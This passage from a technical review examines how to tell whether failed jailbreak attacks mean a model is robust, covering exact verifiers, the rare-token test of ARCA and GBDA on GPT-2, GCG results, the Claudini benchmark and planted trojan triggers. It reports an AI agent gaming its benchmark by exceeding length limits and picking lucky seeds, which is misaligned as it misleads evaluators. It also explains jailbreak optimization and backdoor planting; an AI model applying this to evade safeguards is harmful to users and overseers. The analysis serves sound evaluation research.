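| 4 | 11 | 14,641 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 9 | 59,049 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 9 | 531,441 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

With 20 starts, PGD trailed the grid most in six dimensions, by 17 percentage points, and did better than the grid in two. A single start did about equally well in every dimension, so the gap widened because restarts helped less in six dimensions. They raised PGD's share from 0.60 to 0.96 in one dimension but only from 0.64 to 0.83 in six, probably because twenty starting points cover a line well but leave most of a six-dimensional ball unexplored.

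The grid also had an advantage in six dimensions. It grew from about a thousand points to tens of thousands within the allowed distance, while PGD never had more than 20 starts. The extra points can't fully explain the grid's results, though, because the random search had as many points and found only 81% of the vulnerable images. Lucas and colleagues don't explain this difference. They also don't report how many images the percentages are based on, so small differences between percentages may be noise.

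An evaluator might easily have missed PGD's weakness by testing 20 starts in only one or two dimensions, where PGD matched or beat the grid on a defence known to be broken. A real attack works in 3,072 dimensions, where 20 starts cover far less of the space than they do in six.

The grid isn't a perfect reference either. In two dimensions on the undefended model, it missed 4% of the images known to be vulnerable. The reported shares leave out images that every search missed, so they can only overstate how often each search finds a solution that exists in the slice. A slice may also contain no solution even when the full space has many, so an empty slice is no evidence that the image is safe.

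### Exact verification

An exact verifier also covers the inputs between grid points. It treats the network as a system of equations and checks whether any allowed input produces the wrong label. Given enough time, it either returns such an input or proves that none exists. Such a proof confirms that an attack failed because there was nothing to find, whereas planted solutions and grids can only show that an attack missed something.

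In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a verifier called Reluplex to measure how close a standard attack came to the best possible result. The attack, known as CW after Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong label. Starting from the change that CW found, the researchers used Reluplex to check whether a smaller one would also work. They repeated the check over narrower and narrower ranges until they knew the size of the smallest successful change to within 0.001, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

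One experiment used ten images of digits, with nine wrong labels as targets for each, and a network with only 24 neurons in each of its three layers. When distance was measured by the largest change to any pixel, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases. In these, CW's changes averaged 0.042 and the smallest possible changes averaged 0.038. The smallest possible change was on average 11.6% below CW's, but in many cases it was 30% or 40% below.

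A gap of this size matters when the attacker has a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 0.040, the nearest solution is at 0.038, and the nearest one the attack finds is at 0.042. The attack will fail even though a solution exists within the limit.

CW fell short because gradient descent settled in a local minimum, a point that no small step improves. When the researchers first moved the image slightly toward the known best solution, gradient descent found it. Moving the image in a random direction didn't help much. When the attack did badly on an image for one wrong label, it often did badly on that image for other wrong labels too. This is another reason not to treat repeated failures on the same target as independent evidence.

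The verifier can also show that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues compared the network with an adversarially trained copy on 35 cases that Reluplex had finished for both. The average distance to the nearest solution rose by a factor of about 4.2, from 0.039 to 0.165, although in 7 cases the nearest solution moved closer. No future attack can overturn these results for the 35 cases, but they don't guarantee anything about other images or larger networks.

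Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made exact verification fast enough for whole test sets. Their method applies to networks built from linear operations and simple switches such as the ReLU, which outputs y = max(x, 0). If x is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, they describe the ReLU with a variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

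y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and setting a = 1 forces y = x. A standard optimization program can then search over the switches. In the worst case it has to consider every combination, but it can usually rule out most of them early. In one network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of only 121 could change state within the allowed range of inputs.

The researchers tested four networks of this design, each trained on handwritten digits to withstand a different maximum change ε per pixel. For every test image, the verifier found an adversarial example or proved that none existed. The last column below gives the share of vulnerable images for which PGD found an adversarial example, excluding images that the network got wrong without any attack.

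| ε | Error with no attack | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | PGD's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

These are true measurements of power because the verifier determined whether each image was vulnerable. A small gap in error can be misleading. At ε = 0.1, the two error rates differ by only 0.27 percentage points, but PGD missed about one in nine vulnerable images.

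PGD was most likely to fail when the nearest solution was almost as far away as the limit allowed. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that solutions then occupy less of the space, so fewer starting points lead to one. They warn that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples mostly lie just inside the limit, so that it looks robust when tested with PGD but isn't. The binarization test puts its planted solution exactly at the limit, where gradient attacks are most likely to fail.

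How long exact verification takes and whether it finishes still depend heavily on the network. Verifying the full test set took about ten hours on eight processors for the networks where the verifier resolved every image. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture took almost 40 times as long per image at ε = 0.1, even with a limit of 20 minutes per image, and its worst-case error could only be narrowed to between 4.21% and 7.21%. On the largest network, which had 107,496 ReLUs, the verifier ran out of time on 0.31% of images.

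### Keeping the search space fixed

Attacks on text classifiers search a finite set of rewordings, and researchers can sometimes check the whole set. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a six-word sentence with up to three typos, each replacing a character with one nearby on the keyboard. The sentence has 2,951 possible versions, and a computer can run the classifier on all of them. Such checks exposed weaknesses in classifiers that the researchers had trained on the output of a heuristic attack.

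When the attacker can replace whole words, the number of versions soon becomes too large to search exhaustively. A text of W words, each with T possible substitutes, has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. With 20 words and 10 substitutes for each, that is about 7 × 10^20.

Even when exhaustive search is impossible, researchers can compare attacks fairly by giving them the same search space. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) found that papers on text attacks often introduced a new search algorithm and a new search space together, so a higher success rate might come from a better search or from looser rules about which rewordings count. For example, the paper that introduced the TextFooler attack compared it with an older genetic algorithm, although the two used different filters for acceptable text.

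Yoo and colleagues separated the effects by running each search algorithm in three fixed spaces that drew substitutes from different sources. The table shows some of their results on 500 film reviews classified by BERT, a language model from 2018.

| Search algorithm | Nearby word vectors | HowNet dictionary | WordNet dictionary | Average queries (HowNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change words in random order | 17.6% | 48.8% | 53.4% | 49 |
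| Greedy: make the best single change each time | 20.6% | 78.6% | 59.4% | 214 |
| Beam search: keep the eight best texts each time | 21.8% | 81.2% | 65.8% | 632 |
| Particle swarm: evolve 60 texts together | 21.8% | 82.4% | 65.4% | 2,039 |

In the HowNet search space, switching to particle swarm search raised the success rate from 48.8% to 82.4%. When particle swarm search was used throughout, switching to HowNet substitutes raised the rate from 21.8% to 82.4%. Researchers who changed both at once could easily credit their algorithm with an improvement that came from the search space.

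When attacks search the same space, the results of one can also be used to check another. At least 82.4% of the reviews have a solution in the HowNet space, so the random-order search had a power of at most 59% there. In the space of nearby word vectors, beam search, the particle swarm and a genetic algorithm all stopped at 21.8%. They may have found nearly every solution, but all three ranked candidates by the classifier's confidence in the correct label, so they may have missed the same solutions.

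The choice of space can also make a comparison of search algorithms uninformative. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found that simple rules that choose nearby words without querying the classifier during the search had substantial success in restricted spaces and almost complete success in unrestricted ones. They conclude that the benchmark's tasks are too easy and its restrictions too strict for useful research on search algorithms.

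### The size of prompt space

The space of jailbreak prompts is vastly larger than any of these. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The number of sequences of n tokens is 50,257ⁿ, and for 20 tokens

50,257^20 = 10^(20 × log₁₀ 50,257) ≈ 10^(20 × 4.701) ≈ 10^94

Suppose a computer can test 10,000 sequences per second. The time it needs grows by a factor of 50,257 with each additional token:

| Free tokens | Number of sequences | Time to test them all |
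|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,257 | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 3 days |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 400 years |
| 20 | 10^94 | 3 × 10^82 years |

More computing power barely changes this. A machine a million times faster could search all three-token sequences in a few hours, but searching all four-token sequences would still take about 20 years.

Searching only a slice of the space is less useful for text than for images. A grid over an image works because neighbouring points usually get similar results, so one point represents the region around it. Tokens have no such ordering, so testing every tenth token in the vocabulary would reveal little about the others. An evaluator could fix 18 of the 20 tokens and test every choice of the remaining two. Any solution found that way would be genuine, but finding none would rule out only about one part in 10^85 of the space.

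An evaluator can, however, check a single step of an attack exhaustively. Changing one of 20 tokens gives about a million neighbouring sequences, and GCG tests 512 of them with its usual settings. Testing them all would show whether GCG had overlooked a better replacement, but not whether a solution exists further away, since the route to it may pass through sequences with a higher loss.

The exact verifiers can't be applied directly to language models. The method of Tjeng and colleagues requires a piecewise-linear network, and a language model's attention layers multiply their inputs together. The verifier also struggled with some image classifiers that had only a few thousand ReLUs. Evaluators can instead restrict the attack to prompt sequences short enough to enumerate, as the 2023 test on GPT-2 does, or draw random samples to estimate how common solutions are.

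## The rare-token test on GPT-2

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found that the attacks ARCA and GBDA, with up to 30 tokens to adjust, made the aligned chat model Vicuna produce toxic text in at most 8% of cases. They could not tell whether alignment training had left no inputs that produce toxic text or the attacks had failed to find them. To measure how often the attacks miss working inputs, they ran both on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using targets that brute force had already shown to be reachable.

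### The success rates that needed explaining

Each case in the original experiment began with a harmless conversation from Open Assistant, a public collection of exchanges between people and an assistant. The target was one to three tokens of toxic text, and the attack succeeded if that text appeared anywhere in the reply. The adjustable tokens went either before or after the user's question.

| Model | Alignment training | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after the question | GBDA, tokens after the question |
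|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 67% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | None | 2% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 6% | 8% | 1% |

When the tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded more often on LLaMA than on Vicuna, which suggests that alignment helped. But ARCA succeeded in only 2% of cases on LLaMA when the tokens came before the question. LLaMA had no alignment training, so something else must explain the low rate. Perhaps few solutions exist when the tokens are so far from the reply, or perhaps ARCA is bad at finding them there.

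Distance matters in every chat model because the application adds a marker after the user's message to open the assistant's turn. The attacker can't edit this marker, so it always separates the adjustable tokens from the reply. ARCA's original tests used an easier problem, in which the adjustable tokens came immediately before the output.

### How ARCA and GBDA search

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA and compared it with GBDA and AutoPrompt. ARCA cycles through the token positions, looking at each one for the token that would make the target output most likely. Running the model on every token in the vocabulary would take too long, so ARCA ranks the tokens with a gradient-based estimate, runs the model on the highest-ranked ones and keeps the best.

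AutoPrompt works similarly, but it takes the gradient only at the current token. A gradient is most accurate close to where it is computed, and swapping one token for another is a large jump. ARCA therefore averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, and Jones and colleagues credit this averaging for ARCA's better results when the target output is fixed.

GBDA gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position and uses gradients to adjust these probabilities, rather than swapping tokens during the search. At the end, it picks the most probable token at each position. Its weakness is that a blend of several tokens may score well even though none of them works on its own.

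Jones and colleagues had also noticed that some of their attacks might have failed because no successful prompt existed. They had searched for prompts of two to eight tokens that would make GPT-2 produce each of 592 toxic three-token phrases, and all three attacks failed more often than they succeeded. To allow for phrases that might be impossible to produce, they also calculated a normalized success rate, which counts only the phrases that at least one run of one attack had produced. On this measure, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%.

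The normalized rate leaves out phrases that had no solution, but it also leaves out phrases whose solutions every run missed, so it can make all the attacks look more powerful than they are. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by establishing, without using the attacks, that a solution exists.

### Building a test case

Carlini and colleagues recorded what GPT-2 produced after many different inputs, then chose a target from those outputs. They worked in this order because they expected that if they chose a toxic phrase first, even brute force might never find an input that produces it. The drawback is that the targets are no longer toxic.

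The construction combines the idea behind the binarization test with the brute-force method of Lucas and colleagues. It has six steps:

1. Take a piece of text p from Wikipedia. This text stays fixed.
2. Put a sequence s of N tokens in front of it. Try every possible sequence or, if there are too many, a random sample of 1,000,000.
3. Record the token that GPT-2 produces after each combination of s and p.
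4. Keep p only if the model nearly always produces the same token but occasionally produces another.
5. Make the rarest of the recorded tokens the target q.
6. Give the attack p and q, and let it choose the N tokens in front of p. It passes if the model then produces q.

In the researchers' example, GPT-2 will almost always continue the text "Barack" with "Obama", whatever came before. But if the preceding text is "The first name [", the model is likely to continue with a closing bracket, because the name is now inside brackets. The closing bracket becomes the target, and the attack has to find a sequence of tokens that makes the model produce it after "Barack", though not necessarily the same sequence that the brute-force search found.

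Step 4 requires the recorded tokens to have a small but positive entropy, which is a measure of how varied they are. If π(q) is the share of sequences after which the model produces q, the entropy is

H = −Σ π(q) log₂ π(q)

A text that is always followed by the same token has an entropy of zero, so no other token can serve as a target. If the model produced "Obama" 999,999 times in a million and a closing bracket once, the entropy would be about 0.00002 bits. As an example of high entropy, the researchers mention "How are you doing?", which could have thousands of continuations depending on the context.

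The target q is known to be solvable because step 3 recorded at least one sequence that makes the model produce q, and that sequence is in the attack's search space. The model always picks its most probable next token, so running the same input again gives the same result. The test scores an attack by checking only whether two tokens are identical, which avoids the doubts about judges that affect most jailbreak evaluations.

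Carlini and colleagues built eight sets of test cases from three settings:

- **Prevalence.** This is the solution rate, the share of random sequences that make the model produce the target. They fixed it at 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, which is a rough estimate when it rests on a million samples.
- **Free tokens.** The attack could choose 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens.
- **Target length.** This is the number of output tokens that the attack had to produce.

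The paper doesn't list the target lengths. Two lengths would fit the eight sets and four numbers of free tokens, but that is a guess. The paper also doesn't explain how the construction changes for targets longer than one token, although one could record the next few tokens in step 3.

"Brute force" here probably means random sampling in every set. Even two free tokens give 2.5 billion possible sequences, far more than the million the researchers were prepared to try for each text. Sampling is enough because the test needs only one working sequence for each target.

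Solutions make up a small share of the space, but there are many of them. At a prevalence of one in a million, about 2,500 of the 2.5 billion two-token sequences would be solutions. With 20 tokens, there would be about 10^88 solutions. An attack that fails the test has therefore missed many solutions, rather than just the single sequence an evaluator might plant in a space of the same size.

### The pass rates

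The researchers first gave each attack the same number of tokens as the brute-force search. Because the pass rates were so low, they then allowed 2, 5 and 10 times as many. At the fivefold setting, for example, an attack could use 50 free tokens on a test case built with 10. The table gives averages over the eight sets.

| Free tokens allowed | ARCA | GBDA | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% | 100% |
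| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% | 100% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% | 100% |

Brute force scores 100% by construction, because the researchers kept only targets that it had already hit. The brute-force column therefore proves that solutions exist, and shouldn't be read as the score of a rival attack with the same number of queries. A fresh random search would miss some of the targets.

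With the original number of tokens, ARCA missed the solutions in almost 89% of cases and GBDA in almost 97%. Extra tokens helped both attacks, but with diminishing returns. Going from 5 to 10 times the original number raised ARCA's pass rate by 4.8 percentage points and GBDA's by 0.7, so adding even more would be unlikely to bring either close to 100%. Even at ARCA's best pass rate of 30.6%, a failed attack would multiply the odds that no solution exists by only about 1.4.

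The guarantee is slightly weaker in the rows with extra tokens. A sequence that works on its own may stop working when other tokens come before it, so the original solution is only guaranteed to work if the attack may leave the extra positions empty. The paper doesn't specify whether this was allowed. This hardly affects the conclusion, since the pass rates rose with the number of tokens and the first row doesn't have the problem.

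The averages don't show how each attack did on each set. If the eight sets counted equally, ARCA's 11.1% could mean that it solved about 11% of the cases in every set, or 89% in one set and none in the other seven. The first result would suggest that the search is weak everywhere. The second would suggest that it works well on one kind of problem, perhaps the one with two free tokens and a single target token, and an evaluator would treat such an attack very differently.

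The paper also doesn't give the number of cases in each set or the number of steps each attack ran. Readers who want to use 11.1% as an estimate of ARCA's power therefore can't calculate its margin of error or tell how much of the failure came from stopping early. These omissions don't undermine the basic finding that both attacks, as the researchers ran them, missed most of the solutions.

Carlini and colleagues noted that ARCA and GBDA largely succeed at the tasks they were designed for, and that controlling the output at a distance is much harder. In the test, the fixed text p stands between the free tokens and the output, as the marker for the assistant's turn does in a chat. This text also pushes the model strongly toward a different token, so the attack has to overcome the influence of the words closest to the output.

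### From rare tokens to refusals

Getting GPT-2 to produce a closing bracket after "Barack" is very different from getting an aligned chatbot to give a toxic reply. The researchers used GPT-2 because repeating the brute-force search on a larger model would have taken too much computation. They argued that GPT-2 is easier to attack, so an attack that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on an aligned model.

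Several results support the claim that GPT-2 is easier. In the first experiment, ARCA had its highest success rates on GPT-2, whichever side of the question the tokens were on. Jones and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make a model name each of the 100 US senators. ARCA succeeded 72% of the time on the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and 58% on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Neither model had alignment training, so alignment can't explain the difference.

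Later experiments with GCG support the same conclusion. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, attacked three models with roughly 0.5, 1 and 20 billion parameters and found that success rates fell as size increased. The three models come from different developers, though, so size may not be the only cause. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), researchers trained models not to say the harmless word "purple", then used GCG to try to make them say it. GCG became harder to optimize as the models went through fine-tuning and adversarial training. It needed more tokens and steps, and sometimes a starting point that a person had found by hand.

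These results concern the model, but an attack's difficulty also depends on the target. ARCA made GPT-2 produce toxic text in 67% to 84% of cases, yet passed only 11.1% of the rare-token cases on the same model. The rare-token task was evidently much harder. It allowed at most 20 free tokens instead of 30, and it required the exact target immediately after the fixed text, whereas toxic text counted anywhere in the reply. A hard target may be more difficult to produce on an easy model than an easy target is on a harder model. The argument that GPT-2 is easier therefore doesn't establish that ARCA's power on Vicuna was below 11.1%.

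The test's targets also differ from toxic replies in why they are unlikely. For GPT-2, a closing bracket after "Barack" is unlikely only because the token fits few contexts, whereas developers train aligned models specifically to avoid toxic replies. That training might make some toxic replies unreachable by any sequence of tokens. The test can't rule this out, because every target in it is reachable by design.

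The test shows that ARCA and GBDA can fail at very high rates when solutions exist, even on a small model without alignment training. It doesn't show that Vicuna has solutions, or that ARCA missed any of them. But an evaluator would need a reason to think that the attacks work much better on Vicuna than on the test before treating their failures there as evidence of robustness, and the experiments gave no such reason. Carlini and colleagues likewise concluded that the failure of current attacks is no proof of robustness.

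Testing on the aligned model itself would have made the link more direct. The same six steps would work on Vicuna, with harmless rare tokens as targets and the marker for the assistant's turn included in the fixed text. This would show how well an attack can control Vicuna's output at a distance, but not whether toxic targets are reachable. A million queries for each text would also take far more compute than on GPT-2.

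### The conjecture

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might make aligned language models produce harmful output. They based this on two results. Existing attacks had failed the rare-token test, and the researchers could make models that accept images produce toxic text by altering the image. The second result proved that some inputs to the language model lead to such text.

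Neither reason comes close to proving the conjecture. Because the attacks have low pass rates, they could fail even on a vulnerable model, so their failures don't count against the conjecture. But the pass rates would be just as low if Vicuna were perfectly robust. The image attacks can feed the model inputs that no sequence of tokens produces, so the harmful inputs they found may have no equivalent in text. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't prove the conjecture, and said that the attacks they hoped to see should at least pass their test before anyone considers them reliable.

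The paper was submitted on 26 June 2023, and GCG appeared the following month. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both. In a talk the same year, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini (2023) presented the two projects as one story. He showed the low success rates, gave the two possible explanations, described the test set that brute force can solve, and then introduced GCG as the better attack.

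GCG found solutions for 88 of the 100 harmful strings that GBDA missed, which confirmed the conjecture for Vicuna. This agrees with the rare-token test, where GBDA passed only 3.1% of cases. Zou and colleagues didn't include ARCA in their comparison, so there is no such check for it.

The two Vicuna experiments don't match exactly. Zou and colleagues used different target strings, and their free tokens made up the user's whole message instead of accompanying a harmless question. The models may have differed too. For Vicuna, the earlier paper's appendix links to an announcement of StableVicuna, which Zou and colleagues list as a separate model. So ARCA probably missed solutions that existed in most of its failures in the original experiment, but this hasn't been proven.

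The change in results came from a different target output as well as a better search. Zou and colleagues also tested whether each attack could make a model comply with harmful requests, using an affirmative opening as the target. On Vicuna, the older AutoPrompt succeeded for 95 of 100 requests, against 99 for GCG. ARCA, a refinement of AutoPrompt, would probably have done well too. An evaluator in June 2023 might therefore have broken Vicuna by giving an existing attack a different target. But the new target didn't make every weak search effective, as GBDA still succeeded for only 4 of 100 requests.

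The evidence for other aligned models is mixed. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists GCG success rates on Llama-2-7B from five papers, all using requests from the same collection. The rates range from 23.7% to 88%, and *Sockpuppetting* gives GCG's randomness as the likely cause. But the highest figure comes from an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which one string of tokens had to work for 25 requests at once. When they attacked requests one at a time, GCG succeeded on 56%, so at least part of the range reflects differences in the experiments.

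*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, reports an even lower success rate for GCG on Llama 2, only 2% to 6% of requests, compared with 78% to 83% on Vicuna, depending on where the requests came from. Zou and colleagues had already shown that Llama 2 can be made to comply with far more requests, so 2% to 6% can't be a good estimate of how many have a solution. GCG's success on Vicuna showed that most of the requests had solutions on that model, but when GCG failed on Llama 2, evaluators still couldn't tell whether a request had no solution or GCG had missed it.

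### The missing rerun

Nobody appears to have published a result on the rare-token test for GCG or any later attack. Zou and colleagues didn't use the test, and Carlini's talk moves from the test set straight to GCG's success on Vicuna and Llama 2. We therefore don't know whether GCG, which confirmed the conjecture, meets the minimum standard that came with it.

GCG would probably do better than ARCA, since it considers replacements at every position before each change. But a high success rate on Vicuna doesn't guarantee a high pass rate on GPT-2. When GCG produced the harmful strings, it controlled the whole message, which was 20 tokens long. In this test, an attack may control as few as two tokens, and the fixed text favours a different output.

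The closest later comparison is *Claudini* (2026), which scores many attacks, with lower scores being better. GCG averages 4.43 over five sets of results, and ARCA averages 7.11. ARCA scores better in two of the five sets (3.75 against GCG's 5.04, and 1.28 against 1.78), but scores vary so much between runs that these differences may be due to chance. Replacing ARCA with GCG may therefore not improve the search on every problem.

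An attack's results also depend on its settings. In *Claudini*, GCG's average score improved from 4.43 to 3.26 when an automatic tuning program chose its settings. A pass rate for GCG would therefore mean little unless the evaluator also reported the settings and the number of queries. These scores only compare attacks with one another, so even the best-ranked attack may miss most of the solutions that exist.

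Repeating the rare-token test would take fairly little compute by current standards, because GPT-2 is tiny compared with the models researchers now attack. A useful rerun would report each of the eight sets separately, to show whether an attack fails with few free tokens, with many, or only on longer targets. It could also include ARCA with a stated number of steps, to check how much of the original 89% failure rate came from the algorithm rather than from how the researchers ran it.

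## Reachable strings and hidden triggers as test targets

Carlini and colleagues ran the rare-token test only on GPT-2, because sampling up to a million inputs for every text would have taken too much computation on a larger model. Evaluators can avoid the sampling if they have another reason to believe a solution exists. The target may be a string that the model ought to repeat on request, or an output that someone has trained the model to give after a secret trigger. Researchers have used both kinds of target on models with billions of parameters, though usually to rank attacks or find hidden triggers rather than to interpret a failed jailbreak.

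### Forcing a random string

In *Claudini*, AI agents wrote new attack programs, and the researchers needed a neutral task for comparing them with existing attacks. Each target is a string of 10 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The attack chooses the whole message, which is 15 tokens long, and tries to lower the token-forcing loss on the target. The researchers excluded control tokens and any sequence that would change when converted to text and back.

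Each run is limited to 10^17 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). By the study's formula for compute, a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 14 billion operations per token, so it can process the 25 tokens of message and target nearly 290,000 times within the limit. This is close to the 256,000 queries of a standard GCG attack, although an attack that computes gradients can process the tokens fewer times.

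Random targets keep an attack from benefiting from the meaning of the text. A chat model often begins its replies with an affirmative phrase anyway, which makes such a phrase an easier target. The model has no such tendency to produce a random string, so a low loss has to come from the search. As in the rare-token test, the evaluator doesn't need a judge.

### How firm the guarantee is

*Claudini* describes the task as achievable because the message is longer than the target. The attacker can write out the 10 target tokens and use the other five tokens for an instruction to repeat them. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the rare-token test, where the researchers had already seen GPT-2 produce every target.

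Without the instruction, making messages longer than the targets does not guarantee that every target can be produced. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 possible messages for every possible target. But a model answers most messages with ordinary text, so some targets could still have no message that produces them.

Copying can also fail. The reply has to begin with the first target token, so a model that starts with a polite phrase misses the target even if it then copies the whole string. A single wrong token is also a miss. A random draw picks rare tokens as often as common ones, and a model may be unable to reproduce a token it hardly ever saw in training. How often these failures happen depends on the model and the target, and five tokens leave little room for an instruction to prevent them.

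The only direct evidence comes from Qwen-2.5-7B. An agent running on GPT-5.5 discovered within eight attempts that it could start the search from a message that already contained the target. No other agent found this strategy, which lowered the average loss on new targets to 0.04.

The meaning of that number depends on whether the loss is a total or an average per token. The study's formula sums over the target tokens, but the reported values look like averages. If Llama 2 gave each of its 32,000 tokens the same probability, its loss would be 10.4 per token, or 104 for the whole string. The weakest attacks on Llama 2 had losses between 10 and 15, which makes sense only as an average.

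A loss of 0.04 per token corresponds to a probability of about 96% for each token and 67% for the whole string. If a string's probability is above 50%, each of its tokens must be the most probable one at its position, so a model that always picks its most probable token will produce the string. The probability is above 50% when the loss is below 0.069 per token. Because losses can't be negative, an average of 0.04 means that at least a third of the runs were below 0.069, and probably far more were.

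Many of the Qwen targets therefore have solutions. The study gives no result for the repeat strategy on the other four models, so it is only an assumption that their targets have solutions. An evaluator could easily guarantee this by trying a few repeat instructions on every model and target beforehand and keeping only the targets that the model reproduces.

### How existing attacks scored

The researchers ran 33 existing attacks on five models, using targets that neither the tuning program nor the agents had seen. The attacks' average losses ranged from 3.23 to 17.77, with eleven below 5 and twelve above 10. The table shows the attacks discussed in earlier sections and the best results of each kind.

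| Attack | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM (best existing attack) | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| ARCA | 12.26 | 9.51 | 3.75 | 1.28 | 8.72 | 7.11 |
| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 13.87 | 6.47 | 6.66 | 9.24 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
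| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 | 11.21 |
| I-GCG with tuned settings | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| v82 (written by an agent) | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

Even the best existing attack was far from forcing a typical string. Its loss of 3.23 per token corresponds to a probability of about 4% for each token and about 10^-14 for all ten. On Qwen, none of the 33 attacks averaged a loss below 4.0 with its default settings. The repeat strategy had shown that a loss of 0.04 was possible on that model, so the attacks' high losses there are failures of the search.

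The results for Llama 2 are harder to interpret. Tuned GCG did better than both tuned I-GCG and v82, but it only reached 3.05. The attacks may have missed solutions, or Llama 2 may be unable to repeat many of these strings in such a short message. A quick check of the repeat instruction would have shown which.

The ranking agrees with earlier comparisons. GCG beat AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, as it had on Vicuna, and ARCA beat AutoPrompt and GBDA, as Jones and colleagues had found on GPT-2. But the study reports losses rather than success rates, so its results can't be compared with ARCA's pass rate of 11.1% on the rare-token test. An average loss of 2 could mean that an attack came close to forcing every string, or that it forced half of them and came nowhere near forcing the rest.

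An attack that scores poorly may still be a good jailbreak. Nine of the attacks relied on parts built for jailbreaking, such as a judge that rewards harmful replies or a penalty for refusals. The researchers removed or replaced most of these parts to compare the underlying searches. Three of the four attacks with the worst averages had lost such parts, and they may do much better at jailbreaking.

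### Tuning on the test targets

The researchers also used Optuna, a program that automatically searches for good settings, to improve 25 of the attacks. Each attack got 100 trials on Qwen with the same five training targets. The loss on those targets kept falling while the loss on new targets stalled.

| I-GCG-LSGM on Qwen | Loss on training targets | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
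| Tuned settings | 1.70 | 2.45 |

Tuning helped, but it widened the gap between old and new targets from 0.24 to 0.75. The lowest loss in any Optuna trial was 1.41, for the related attack I-GCG, which then scored 2.24 on new Qwen targets.

The tuned settings sometimes made attacks much worse on other models. The ADC attack improved from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen but worsened from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama 2, and its average over the five models worsened from 4.47 to 6.03. An evaluator who tunes an attack on a set of known-solvable targets and then reports its pass rate on the same set will overestimate how well the attack works. The final measurement needs new targets, and preferably a model not used in the tuning.

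The agents' programs had a similar weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote v82, which tied for the best average and had a loss of only 0.27 on new Qwen targets. But it did worse than ordinary GCG on Llama 2, even though the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model.

Programs that the agents developed on this harmless task also outperformed existing attacks on a separate test against a model hardened to resist prompt injections. The exception was the repeat strategy, which had the lowest loss on random strings but did worse on the prompt-injection test than the best tuned existing attack. It passes the random-string task by starting from part of the answer, which a real jailbreak attacker doesn't have. The researchers therefore told the agent to stop using it and left it out of their main comparison.

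Evaluators also have to enforce the limits of a test when an agent does the optimizing. In another experiment, an agent that had run out of legitimate improvements began to use longer strings than the rules allowed, pick lucky random seeds and start each run from the best string of the previous one. These changes greatly reduced the loss on the training target but didn't help on new targets.

### Planting a trigger by training

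A trigger is an input that makes a model produce an output chosen by whoever trained it. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a trojan or backdoor. A planted trigger gives an evaluator a target known to be solvable, as long as someone has checked that the trigger works on the finished model. The binarization test changed only the last layer of an image classifier, whereas trigger training can alter the whole network.

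In one task of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, teams tried to recover triggers planted in language models. *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), the organisers' announcement, describes this task and a separate one on eliciting forbidden behaviour from a safety-trained model. The trigger task used two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters.

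The organisers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 triggers, 10 for each of 100 target strings. In one example, a harmless sentence about investing made the model output a command that would sabotage a computer if a program ran it. The teams received all 100 target strings, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 strings, using at most two days on one high-end graphics processor.

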